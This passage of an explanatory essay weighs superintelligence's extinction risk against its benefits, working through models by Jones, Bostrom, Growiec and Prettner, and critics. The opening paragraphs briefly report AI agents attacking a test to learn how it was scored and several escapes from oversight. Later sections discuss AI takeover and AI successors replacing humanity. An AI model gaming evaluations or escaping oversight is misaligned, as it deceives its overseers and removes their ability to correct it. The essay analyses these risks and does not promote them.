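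The incidents are weaker evidence about goals. OpenAI had asked the agents to practise hacking, and METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. That resembles the boat that went in circles collecting points more than an attempt to seize power. Anthropic's faulty tests also fit the human-frailty diagnosis, but they show that even a company with many safety specialists makes such mistakes.

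In the worked example, the only remaining barriers are harmless goals and oversight. Someone could bring the risk down from 5% to 0.01% by claiming a 1% chance of harmful goals and a 1% chance that oversight would then fail. But after several escapes in one summer by systems far weaker than a superintelligence, a 1% failure rate for oversight needs better evidence than the companies' practice has so far provided. The breaches don't themselves give a failure rate, because that would require knowing how many tests went as planned.

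## How much risk of extinction would economic growth be worth?

Someone who accepts that the risk is 5% can still argue that the benefits outweigh it. Economists have studied growth more than any other benefit, and to weigh it against extinction they have to measure income and lives in the same unit. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) used the value of a statistical life, which is what people or governments pay to reduce small risks of death, scaled up to one expected death. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

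That is roughly the American figure, which comes to $250,000 per year of life for a 40-year-old who can expect to live another 40 years. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. The results in Jones's journal article *The AI Dilemma* (2024) depend mostly on this ratio and on how fast extra consumption loses value.

### When to stop

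In Jones's first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but every year of use carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. People have to decide how long to run it. If they run it for one more year, they gain 10% more consumption in every later year. They also risk losing all of those years, each of which is worth v years of consumption. They should therefore stop when

v = yearly growth ÷ yearly risk of extinction.

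With 10% growth and a 1% risk, they should stop when v reaches 10. The value of v starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money does them less good. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value and which economists also call risk aversion.

- If γ is 1 ("log utility"), v rises with the natural logarithm of consumption. To raise it by 4, consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.
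- If γ is 2, v = 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57. People should stop after four and a half years, by which time they have taken a 4% risk.
- If γ is 3, they should stop after 2.4 years and a 2% risk.

If the risk is 2% a year, growth divided by risk is only 5. Since v is already 6, people should stop at once in all three cases. Jones writes that he made up both risk figures, yet under log utility, doubling the risk changes the best choice from accepting a one-in-three chance of human extinction to taking no risk at all.

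The answer also depends on how rich people are. If γ is 2, v is 2.5 for someone who consumes half as much as the average American, so 10% growth would justify starting at any risk below 4% a year. For someone who consumes twice the average, v is 13 and the limit is about 0.8% a year. Most people consume far less than the average American, so Jones's figures may understate the risk they would take if they got their share of the growth.

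### Why unlimited wealth is worth so little

The table shows how much a year of life is worth at different levels of consumption, measured in years of today's consumption.

| Consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as high | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Ten times as high | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7 | 6.5 |

When γ is above 1, the value of a year of life has a ceiling, which economists call bounded utility. If γ is 2, unlimited wealth raises the value of a year from 6 to 7, while death lowers it from 6 to 0. A person who would otherwise consume the same amount for ever should therefore refuse unlimited wealth if it carries more than a 1 in 7 chance of death.

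If γ is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and people should accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists mostly work with values above 1. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also prefer values above 1, in line with most of the estimates they cite. They warn, however, that γ has to describe both how people spread their spending over time and how they feel about extinction, and one value may not fit both. Also, nobody has observed how people value a thousandfold increase in consumption.

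### A single gamble

Jones's second model is closer to the worked example. All the risk comes at the moment people launch the AI, and if they survive, growth is faster afterwards. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year forever and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The model discounts later years by 2% a year, half of which comes from the 1% chance of dying.

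For infinite consumption and a γ of 2, the highest acceptable risk is easy to work out by hand:

1/(1 + 6) × 1/(1 + 1) = 1/14 ≈ 7.1%.

The first fraction is the 1 in 7 chance from above. The second accounts for people getting richer even without AI. Its last term is ordinary growth divided by the discount rate, 2% ÷ 2% = 1, so ordinary growth brings half of the possible gain and AI adds the other half.

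The next table gives the highest acceptable risk in other cases. The figures for 4% growth come from applying Jones's formula to a rate he did not use. In the last two columns, AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

| γ | 4% growth | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 12% | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
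| 2 | 2.5% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

If AI brings 10% growth but doesn't lengthen lives, the 5% risk in the worked example is acceptable at a γ of 1.01, slightly too high at 2 and far too high at 3. These cut-offs can also be used to calculate B, the benefits of success converted into saved lives, which had to exceed about 421 million for the 5% risk to be acceptable. For 10% growth, B is about 4.3 billion lives at a γ of 1.01, 410 million at 2 and 150 million at 3.

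The danger in the worked example is ten years away, which slightly weakens the case for launching, because people will have more to lose by then if consumption grows by 2% a year. At a γ of 2, the cut-off falls from 4.9% to about 4.0% for 10% growth, and from 7.1% to 5.8% for infinite consumption.

Growth of 10% a year is a generous assumption, as Jones says, since the United States has averaged about 2% for 150 years. The groups outside the AI industry in Karger and colleagues' survey expected no more than 4%. At that rate, the risk in the worked example is justified only if utility is close to logarithmic. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) cites a forecast that AI and other automation will add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points to American growth. An extra 0.6 points would justify a risk of about 1% if γ is 2.

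### Longer lives

Halving the death rate raises the cut-offs so much because it adds years of life, and extra years don't diminish in value the way extra consumption does. At a combined discount rate of 2%, all future years together are worth 1/0.02 = 50 undiscounted years. If the death rate falls by half a point, the discount rate falls to 1.5% and the total rises to about 67. A 25% risk of extinction would bring that total back to 50, so the longer lives alone would justify a risk of that size, and a higher γ hardly reduces it.

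The calculation assumes that the death rate without AI would stay at 1% forever. If ordinary medicine halved it after 50 years, the cut-off for 10% growth at a γ of 2 would fall from 29% to about 20%. That is still four times the risk in the worked example, so someone who expects superintelligence to double lifespans has a much better argument than someone who expects only wealth. Bostrom has since built a model that measures the benefits of superintelligence in life expectancy.

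Caring more about the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. Jones tries a combined discount rate of 0.55% instead of 2%. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, the cut-off at a γ of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the cut-off rises from 30% to 91%, because success lowers the discount rate to 0.05%, so the future counts as 2,000 years instead of about 180.

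Much of this increase comes from additional people. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. He also considers a case where the same number of people are born every year and nobody discounts the future. In that case, doubling lifespans doubles the number of people alive at any time, and someone who wants to maximize total welfare would accept a risk of extinction of up to 50%. Anyone who doubts that a larger population is a benefit in itself should accept a smaller risk.

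### How much a year of life is worth

Growiec and Prettner asked the same question and got much more cautious answers. In their main case, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3%, and γ is 1.5. The highest acceptable one-off risk is then 0.28%. With a γ of 2 it is about 0.001%, and with log utility it is 45%.

The gap between 0.001% and Jones's 7.1% comes mostly from how the two models value life, not from growth or discounting. Growiec and Prettner set the value of life to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. In their main case, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. People pay far less than that for safety. If a year of life were worth six years of consumption, the cut-off in their main case would be about 16%, and the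 5% risk would fall well below it.

Their paper is more useful on the timing of the danger. Jones models the risk as a single gamble that is settled immediately, but a system that behaves well at first could cause a catastrophe decades later, for example if its goals no longer suit changed circumstances and nobody can correct them. In their main case, people should accept AI that is certain to cause extinction only if the extinction comes at least 196 years later. If the yearly risk instead keeps growing, even slowly, as people get richer, they should never accept it. These figures also depend on the very high value of life, but a continuing danger would lower Jones's cut-offs too.

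### Many deaths or one extinction

In Jones's model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse and would choose lower cut-offs. The model counts the lost welfare of future generations, at a discount, but it leaves out anything else that is bad about extinction, such as the end of every culture and project.

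People who care about that can add it. If they think extinction is twice as bad as the model implies, every cut-off halves. At a γ of 2, the cut-off for 10% growth becomes 2.4% if lives don't get longer and 14.5% if they do.

Growiec and Prettner give another reason to treat the two risks differently. A person who takes a deadly risk may leave children behind, but nobody survives an extinction. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from what people pay for car safety or the extra pay they demand for dangerous work. These estimates may therefore be a poor guide to the risks people would accept for humanity as a whole.

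### Waiting

Jones compares launching with never launching. He notes that safety research, which he discussed in a 2025 paper on spending, might lower the risk, and that it may be best to wait until it does. To value a delay using his model, suppose again that waiting ten years would cut the risk from 5% to 2.5%. The table gives the value of each choice per person alive today, in years of today's consumption, assuming 10% growth and a γ of 2.

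| Choice | AI does not lengthen lives | AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never launch | 325.0 | 325.0 |
| Launch now at 5% risk | 324.6 | 435.1 |
| Launch in ten years at 2.5% risk | 329.1 | 422.0 |

If AI brings only wealth, waiting is best, because ten years without fast growth is a small loss. If AI also lengthens lives, launching now is better, and halving the risk justifies a delay of only about four years. Houlden (2024) added the option of a pause to Jones's model in a forum post, but a coding error initially hid the best solutions. In his corrected version from August 2025, some delay is best for certain input values.

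Acemoglu and Lensman study waiting as a way to learn whether a new technology is dangerous. In their model, the technology grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous, and some industries that have adopted it will then be unable to go back. In their example, the chance that it is disastrous starts at 20%, and if it is, the disaster comes after 20 years on average. By Bayes' rule, that chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do least damage, then in others as confidence grows.

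In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The result does not depend on risk aversion, since people in the model care only about expected output.

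Their disaster leaves survivors, however, and people learn about the danger even if hardly anyone uses the technology. In the worked example, people would learn nothing from ten years without a disaster before the launch, so waiting would help only if they used the time to test the system or make it safer.

### Is standing still safe?

In Jones's second model, AI is the only source of extinction risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that stopping progress is not safe if dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons already exist. Growth may bring protective technologies sooner and, as Aschenbrenner argued earlier, lead people to spend more on safety. They find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth increases consumption and reduces risk.

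Suppose that other dangers carry a 20% risk of extinction per century and that a successful superintelligence would end them all. At a γ of 2, Jones's cut-off for 10% growth then rises from 4.9% to about 15%, for the same reason that longer lives raise it. If the other dangers total only 5% per century, the cut-off rises to about 7%. Growiec and Prettner doubt that AI would reduce these dangers overall, since it could also help people design pathogens or make a nuclear war more likely to escalate.

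In an earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) add that faster progress means less time at each stage of technology. If a stage carries a risk of 0.5% a year, getting through it in five years instead of ten cuts the total risk from about 5% to 2.5%. This works only if the danger accumulates year by year. They accept that acceleration can raise the total risk if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration is itself dangerous. People who fear a race to superintelligence think both are true of AI. In the worked example, the 5% risk comes from the launch, so launching sooner would not reduce the risk, and would increase it if the developers had to skip safety tests.

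## Do the lives that AI could save justify the risk?

Longer lives raised the acceptable risk in Jones's model far more than wealth did. Bostrom (2026) bases his whole case on longer lives in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 62 million people die each year, and he thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases that kill most of them and even reverse ageing, so each year without it means deaths that it could have prevented. The argument surprised many readers because Bostrom had spent much of his career warning that AI might destroy humanity's future.

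### Surgery or Russian roulette

Opponents of the race to superintelligence sometimes compare it to Russian roulette, in which a player risks death but would be safe if he left the gun alone. Bostrom thinks the comparison fails because nobody is safe now. He compares people today to a patient with severe heart disease who has perhaps several months to live. A bypass operation might kill the patient, but if it works it brings many years of better health. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, at the risk of dying first.

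The surgery comparison describes each person's position well, but not humanity's, because nobody's children would survive a failed launch. Bostrom sets this difference aside by taking a person-affecting view, which counts only the welfare of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. (His calculations cover only people alive now.) An impersonal view also counts the welfare of people whose existence depends on our choice.

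### When a launch lengthens lives

People alive today can expect to live about 40 more years on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would lower everyone's death rate to that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. If the rate stayed there, people would live for another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years, on average. Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy if

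(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Bostrom also allows for better lives. If m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after, the rule is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

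If life after the launch were twice as good, the two limits would rise to 98.6% and 66.7%.

The 5% risk in the worked example easily passes this test. Taking it would raise life expectancy if success added just over two years to the average remaining life of 40 years, since 0.95 × 42.1 ≈ 40. Twenty extra years is half of an average remaining life, so giving that to each of 8 billion people is worth 4 billion lives, far above the break-even point of 421 million. Giving each person an extra 1,360 years is worth 272 billion lives.

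### How firm is the 97%?

The 97% limit depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. At a 3% discount rate, calculated as in Jones's model, the 40 years without superintelligence are worth 1/(1/40 + 0.03) ≈ 18.2 undiscounted years, and the 1,400 years with it are worth only 32.6. The limit then falls to 1 − 18.2/32.6, or about 44%. Bostrom does not state this figure, but it follows from his formulas, as do all the figures below except those in the first row, which are his own.

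| How later years count | Highest acceptable risk if people can expect 1,400 years | If they can expect 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 33% |
| Discounted at 0.5% a year | 81% | 28% |
| Discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 15% |
| Discounted at 3%, and extra years lose value | 35% | 11% |

Bostrom treats 3% as a medium rate, but the median rate of pure time preference in Drupp and colleagues' survey is only 0.5%. At that rate, the limit is still 81%.

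The last row allows for risk aversion. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails, although the simple rule treats it as an even bet. He therefore assumes that extra years lose value as people have more of them, with a γ of 0.26, taken from health economics. (Jones's γ describes extra consumption, not extra years.) This correction is mild, because someone with that γ who doesn't discount future years would still accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life, which most people would presumably refuse too. The estimates also come from people with ordinary lifespans, who have no experience of choosing between lives that last centuries.

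So the 97% figure is fragile, but every limit in the table is above 5%. Someone who opposes the launch in the worked example has to object to the model itself or show that waiting would be better.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's timing models let people delay the launch while researchers make the system safer. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today and r the rate at which safety work reduces it, so that the risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt). Meanwhile people go on dying at the rate m₀. If years are not discounted, the wait that gives the longest life expectancy is

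t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

and if this comes out negative, people should launch at once. The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 50% risk today, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 29 years |
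| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 11.3 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.7 years |

The longest waits before launch make sense when safety progress is neither slow nor very fast, because slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary. Discounting future years lengthens these waits because it greatly reduces the value of the centuries people could gain, while the danger of dying soon counts for nearly as much as before. But if life after launch would be much better, discounting can shorten the wait, since an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

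Some of the recommended launches are still very dangerous. In a version with risk aversion, a 3% discount rate and lives that become twice as good, a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year justifies waiting 8.4 years. A launch at that point would still have a 21% chance of killing everyone.

These models probably exaggerate the harm of a short wait. A constant death rate that gives people 40 more years on average is an annual rate of 2.5%, or 200 million deaths a year. Only 62 million people, about 0.8% of the population, actually die each year, because most people are young or middle-aged and will not die for decades. The difference hardly affects the choice between launching and never launching, but it matters a great deal for delays of a few years. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, using 0.8% in Bostrom's formula lengthens the best wait from eight months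 to about 11 years, or slightly less after allowing for an aging population.

The same correction lengthens the justified delay in the worked example, which supposes that waiting would cut the risk from 5% to 2.5%. That reduction would justify waiting about 13 months at the model's death rate, but about three and a half years at the actual death rate, which is close to the four years that Jones's model gave.

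### A pause just before the launch

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built a system that could become superintelligent, because researchers can then study the system and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years and 2% a year after that. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, and 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%.

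In the worked example, a 3.6-month pause would cut the risk from 5% to about 3.5%, preventing about 120 million expected deaths. About 19 million people would die of other causes during the pause.

When Bostrom also lets people choose how quickly to build the system, most of his scenarios favour building it quickly and then pausing, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice relies on rates of progress that he chose for illustration. If safety work had no burst of progress and cut a 5% risk by only 10% a year, his basic model would recommend no pause. The model also assumes that hurrying does not make the system more dangerous, which people who fear a race between companies would dispute.

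Another version adds safety tests. The developers don't know how dangerous their system is, and treat seven levels of risk between 1% and 99% as equally likely. They test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. Its chance of failing a test equals its current chance of killing everyone, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. Even such weak tests help, because developers can launch sooner after a series of passes and wait longer after failures. In a scenario where the system is five years away and safety improves by 10% a year until then, testing raises the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. Bostrom notes that testing works only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

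He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. Nobody fully controls the timing, and an attempt to pause could backfire, for example by moving the work to less careful developers.

### Killing some people so that others live longer

In a footnote, Bostrom allows x to mean the expected share of humanity that dies, instead of the chance that everyone dies. One commenter on the paper pointed out that the simple rule would then favour a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the other 3% lives of 1,400 years, because the average is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than 40. Almost everyone would find that plan monstrous. A 97% chance that everyone dies seems even worse, since the plan would leave survivors who could have children.

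Bostrom replied that the rule determines only when a launch raises life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable, and that his later models include more considerations. He also suggested that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. Such a lottery also leaves people with extremely unequal lives, which matters to some egalitarians.

The reply about later models is insufficient, because the commenter's comparison works at any level of risk. In the worked example, the matching plan would kill 400 million people, chosen at random, so that everyone else could live for centuries. Bostrom's distinction between killing and taking a risk is more convincing. Governments approve vaccines that will kill a few unlucky people, because everyone's chances improve, but they may not kill a few people to obtain a vaccine. Launching is more like approving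 a vaccine. Still, no vaccine could kill everyone at once, and the distinction doesn't address the commenter's point that it is better for some people to survive than for none to.

### What people want besides long lives

The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being and ignores most of what they want. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but answers like these would not show that people are irrational. Someone may want her children to grow up, or want humanity to continue, more than she wants extra centuries for herself. (Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, which raises questions of its own.)

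Bostrom considers concern for relatives and expects its effects to roughly cancel out. Grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, who have more years to lose, while younger people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents. This covers only relatives who are already alive. Haggstrom points out that the calculation leaves out the wish for later generations to exist, even though the people who have that wish exist now.

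Even a modest wish for humanity to survive can change the timing a great deal. Suppose a launch today has a 50% risk, safety work cuts that risk by 5% a year, and future years of life count as much as present ones. Bostrom's basic formula gives a wait of about nine years and a 32% risk at launch. If people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to improve humanity's chance of survival, they could wait about 22 years, and the risk would fall to 16%.

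Haggstrom also regards the restriction to existing people as a "deniability clause", which allows Bostrom to disown reckless conclusions as the results of a calculation. Bostrom answered a similar complaint in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out, which is normal practice in philosophy. But the comparison with surgery and the slogan about the harbour are stated without that qualification, and readers are likely to remember them longer than the model's limits.

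### Would superintelligence deliver the extra years?

Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But he assumes that it can stop ageing, that everyone receives the treatment, and that death rates fall as soon as the launch succeeds. He expects any medical breakthroughs from slightly weaker AI to take years to reach most people, because clinical trials and worldwide supply take time. Treatments designed by a superintelligence might face some of the same delays.

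The simple rule can favor taking the risk even when there is a great deal of doubt about all this. Suppose that success either gives everyone 1,400 years or doesn't lengthen lives at all. Taking a 5% risk still raises life expectancy if the chance of the long lives is at least 1 in 650. With a 3% discount rate, that chance has to be at least about 7% for the risk to be worth taking. These chances are far higher than the one in Pascal's mugging, but without discounting, the case for taking the risk can still depend entirely on a result that will probably not happen.

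Average remaining life also doesn't show how the benefits are distributed. If only one person in a hundred received the treatment, the average would still rise to about 54 years, enough to justify a 25% risk under the simple rule, even though the other 99 would bear that risk and gain nothing. Bostrom's models include no outcome worse than death, but some commenters argued that a powerful AI, or the people who control it, could keep others in permanent servitude, which would be worse.

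Bostrom accepts that other treatments for ageing would justify a longer wait for superintelligence. He calculates that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would expose them to no more risk of death than a wait of less than ten years does now. One critic objected that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although his conclusion depends on it. Bostrom replied that longevity research has made slow progress so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

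This objection is a weak argument for never launching, because accepting the 5% risk would still raise life expectancy unless people were about 95% sure that ordinary medicine would bring everyone the same 1,400 years. It is a stronger argument for delay. Narrow systems that design drugs but cannot act on their own might prevent many of the 62 million deaths a year at much less risk, so fewer people would die during the wait.

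### People who do not exist yet

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom took an impersonal view and concluded instead that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of other star systems by more than 10 million years. If humanity could eventually settle those systems, an enormous number of people could live good lives there, and every second of delay prevents some of them from existing. But the galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years would lose only a tiny fraction of those lives, whereas extinction would lose them all. If the future could last a billion years, a 10-million-year delay would lose one per cent of it, which is as much as a one-percentage-point risk of extinction would lose on average.

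Haggstrom quotes a similar claim from Bostrom in 2013, that lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. A year's delay would lead to at most 62 million deaths, so by Bostrom's figure it would be worthwhile even if it lowered the risk by less than a millionth of a point. If only the present population counts, the delay has to lower the risk by about 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile, more than a million times the reduction needed by Bostrom's figure.

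According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, he already thought then that the person-affecting view favours speed, because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die within the century. So he has not simply changed his mind.

In *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, Thornley explains why intuitions about such views conflict. Future lives could contain the things that make our own lives worth living, such as joy, knowledge and love. Yet if we decline to create a happy person, nobody is worse off, so we seem to wrong no one. An impersonal view may also require present people to make great sacrifices for a slightly lower chance of extinction.

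One critic argued that if earlier generations had followed Bostrom's person-affecting rule, they would have gambled humanity's survival on any faint hope of immortality, and we would probably not be here. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may live thousands of years from now, so the person-affecting view is closer to how societies decide. That is true, but a society can care less about later generations and still care whether there are any. Governments also plan for nuclear waste that will outlast everyone now alive.

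The impersonal case depends on very large numbers of future people. *It's good to create happy people*, a forum post, suggests that the future could contain 10⁵² people or more. But if other dangers stay high, as in Thorstad's simple model, the expected future is only centuries long and a delay of millions of years makes no sense. Anyone unsure which view is right has to decide how to combine them. If they weight each view by how likely it is to be true, the one with the larger numbers nearly always determines the result. Bostrom mentions a "moral parliament" instead, in which each view has influence in proportion to its plausibility. It could easily agree on the 3.6-month pause, which benefits both present and future people, but would have to bargain over a delay of 20 years.

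### Could AI carry on in our place?

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, disputes the assumption that an AI takeover would leave the future empty. If an asteroid killed everyone, nobody would be left to build another civilisation, but AI systems that replaced humanity could build one. If they were conscious and had good lives, much of what matters from an impersonal view would survive. Barnett also sees little reason to assume their values would be worse than those of future humans. He therefore gives more weight to the people alive now, whom faster progress could save. Bostrom's 2026 models leave out the moral status of digital minds.

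Suppose that AI successors would achieve a share s of the value that humanity would have achieved. Removing the 5% risk in the worked example would then save 5% × (1 − s) of the future's value. Even if s is 90%, that is 0.5%, or 5 million years of a billion-year future. A ten-year delay that removed the risk would lose more value than it saved only if the successors would achieve more than 99.99998% of what humanity would have. On an impersonal view, caution is therefore still better if the successors would do even slightly worse than humanity.

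Barnett's argument works better as a claim about ignorance. If nobody can tell whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse than a human one, the expected loss might be close to zero or even negative. But we have some reasons to expect it to be worse. Nobody knows whether AI systems can be conscious, and if they can't, a universe full of them might contain no welfare. If a system killed 8 billion people to achieve its goals, that would also be some evidence that its values were bad. And for anyone who cares about the people alive now, a flourishing AI civilisation would do nothing to make up for their deaths.

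## Is reducing the risk worth paying for if the technology is coming anyway?

Someone who thinks that longer lives or faster growth make superintelligence worth a 5% risk still has a reason to lower the risk. If success in the worked example is again worth a billion lives, launching at a 5% risk has an expected net gain of 550 million lives. If a safety measure cuts the risk to 4%, the net gain rises to 640 million. Skipping the measure would therefore be a mistake unless its expense and delay did at least as much harm as losing 90 million lives.

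Removing one percentage point of risk is worth 1% of everything at stake, both the 8 billion lives and the benefits. If success would give everyone 1,400 years of life, the benefit is worth 272 billion lives by the earlier calculation. That puts the total at stake at 280 billion lives, so each percentage point is worth 2.8 billion. The people with the highest hopes for AI therefore have the most to gain from making it safe.

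Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers' choices change the odds of disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. He concludes that people have to decide how to build AI as well as whether to build it.

### How much would it be worth spending?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will develop AI and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. At the usual American value of a statistical life, about $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). But the $100,000 protects all of a person's remaining years, so it makes sense to spread the payment out. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, the payment comes to roughly 5% to 10% of income a year.

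Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans lost nearly 4% of GDP because people cut back their activity to avoid a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. In an earlier paper, he and two co-authors used an early death rate estimate of 0.44% and calculated that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

These figures show what it would be worth to remove a risk, but spending might not remove it. In Jones's model, people spend a share of their income on safety every year for ten years, after which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. Without any spending, the risk is 1%. Half of that would remain however much people spent. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest, and spending another year's GDP would remove half of what was then left. If total spending is x years of GDP, the remaining risk is therefore

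1% × (½ + ½ × ½ˣ).

More spending on safety is worthwhile until the last dollar buys only a dollar's worth of safety. In the baseline case, that happens at 15.8% of GDP a year. Over ten years, this adds up to 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk to 0.67%. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
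| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| The risk starts at 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| People also care about one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

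The model counts only people alive now, except in the last row. With the worked example's 5% risk and Jones's other baseline figures, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is about 33% of GDP a year, which would lower it to about 2.8%. The United States has spent that large a share of GDP on defence only during the Second World War.

Because his inputs are guesses, Jones ran the model 10 million times with random values. He drew the initial risk from between 0% and 2%, the share of that risk that could be removed from between 0% and 100%, and the value of a life from between $5 million and $15 million. He also varied the effectiveness of spending and the time until the danger arrives. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and averaged 8.1%. When he raised the upper limit on the initial risk to 10%, the average was 20.7%. The 65% is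 a share of runs with assumed inputs, so it is not the probability that such spending is justified.

In 33% of the runs, the best amount to spend was zero. In the baseline case, by Jones's rough formula, the first dollar spent buys about three dollars' worth of safety. If the risk or the effectiveness of spending were less than about a third as large, the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth, and the best amount would be zero. In practice, some spending may be worthwhile even then, because people can start with the cheapest and most effective measures. Even if most safety research is a waste of money, better security for the computers that store a dangerous model may be worth paying for.

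### Can money buy safety?

In his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praised Jones's paper for its boldness but questioned most of its assumptions. He pointed out that Covid clearly killed people and the cost of fighting it was well defined. The danger from AI is more speculative, and it is less clear what spending to reduce it would achieve.

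Lashkari also doubted the surveys of AI researchers that Jones cites. He raised the usual problems of framing and overconfidence, and quoted two critics of AI Impacts. Nirit Weiss-Blatt complained that people already worried about existential risk had funded and worded its survey, and Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI research society, said many of its questions took the "AI-doomer" perspective. But Jones's baseline risk of 1% is a fifth of the median in the 2023 survey. With his other baseline figures, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk would fall to zero only if that median were about 15 times too high.

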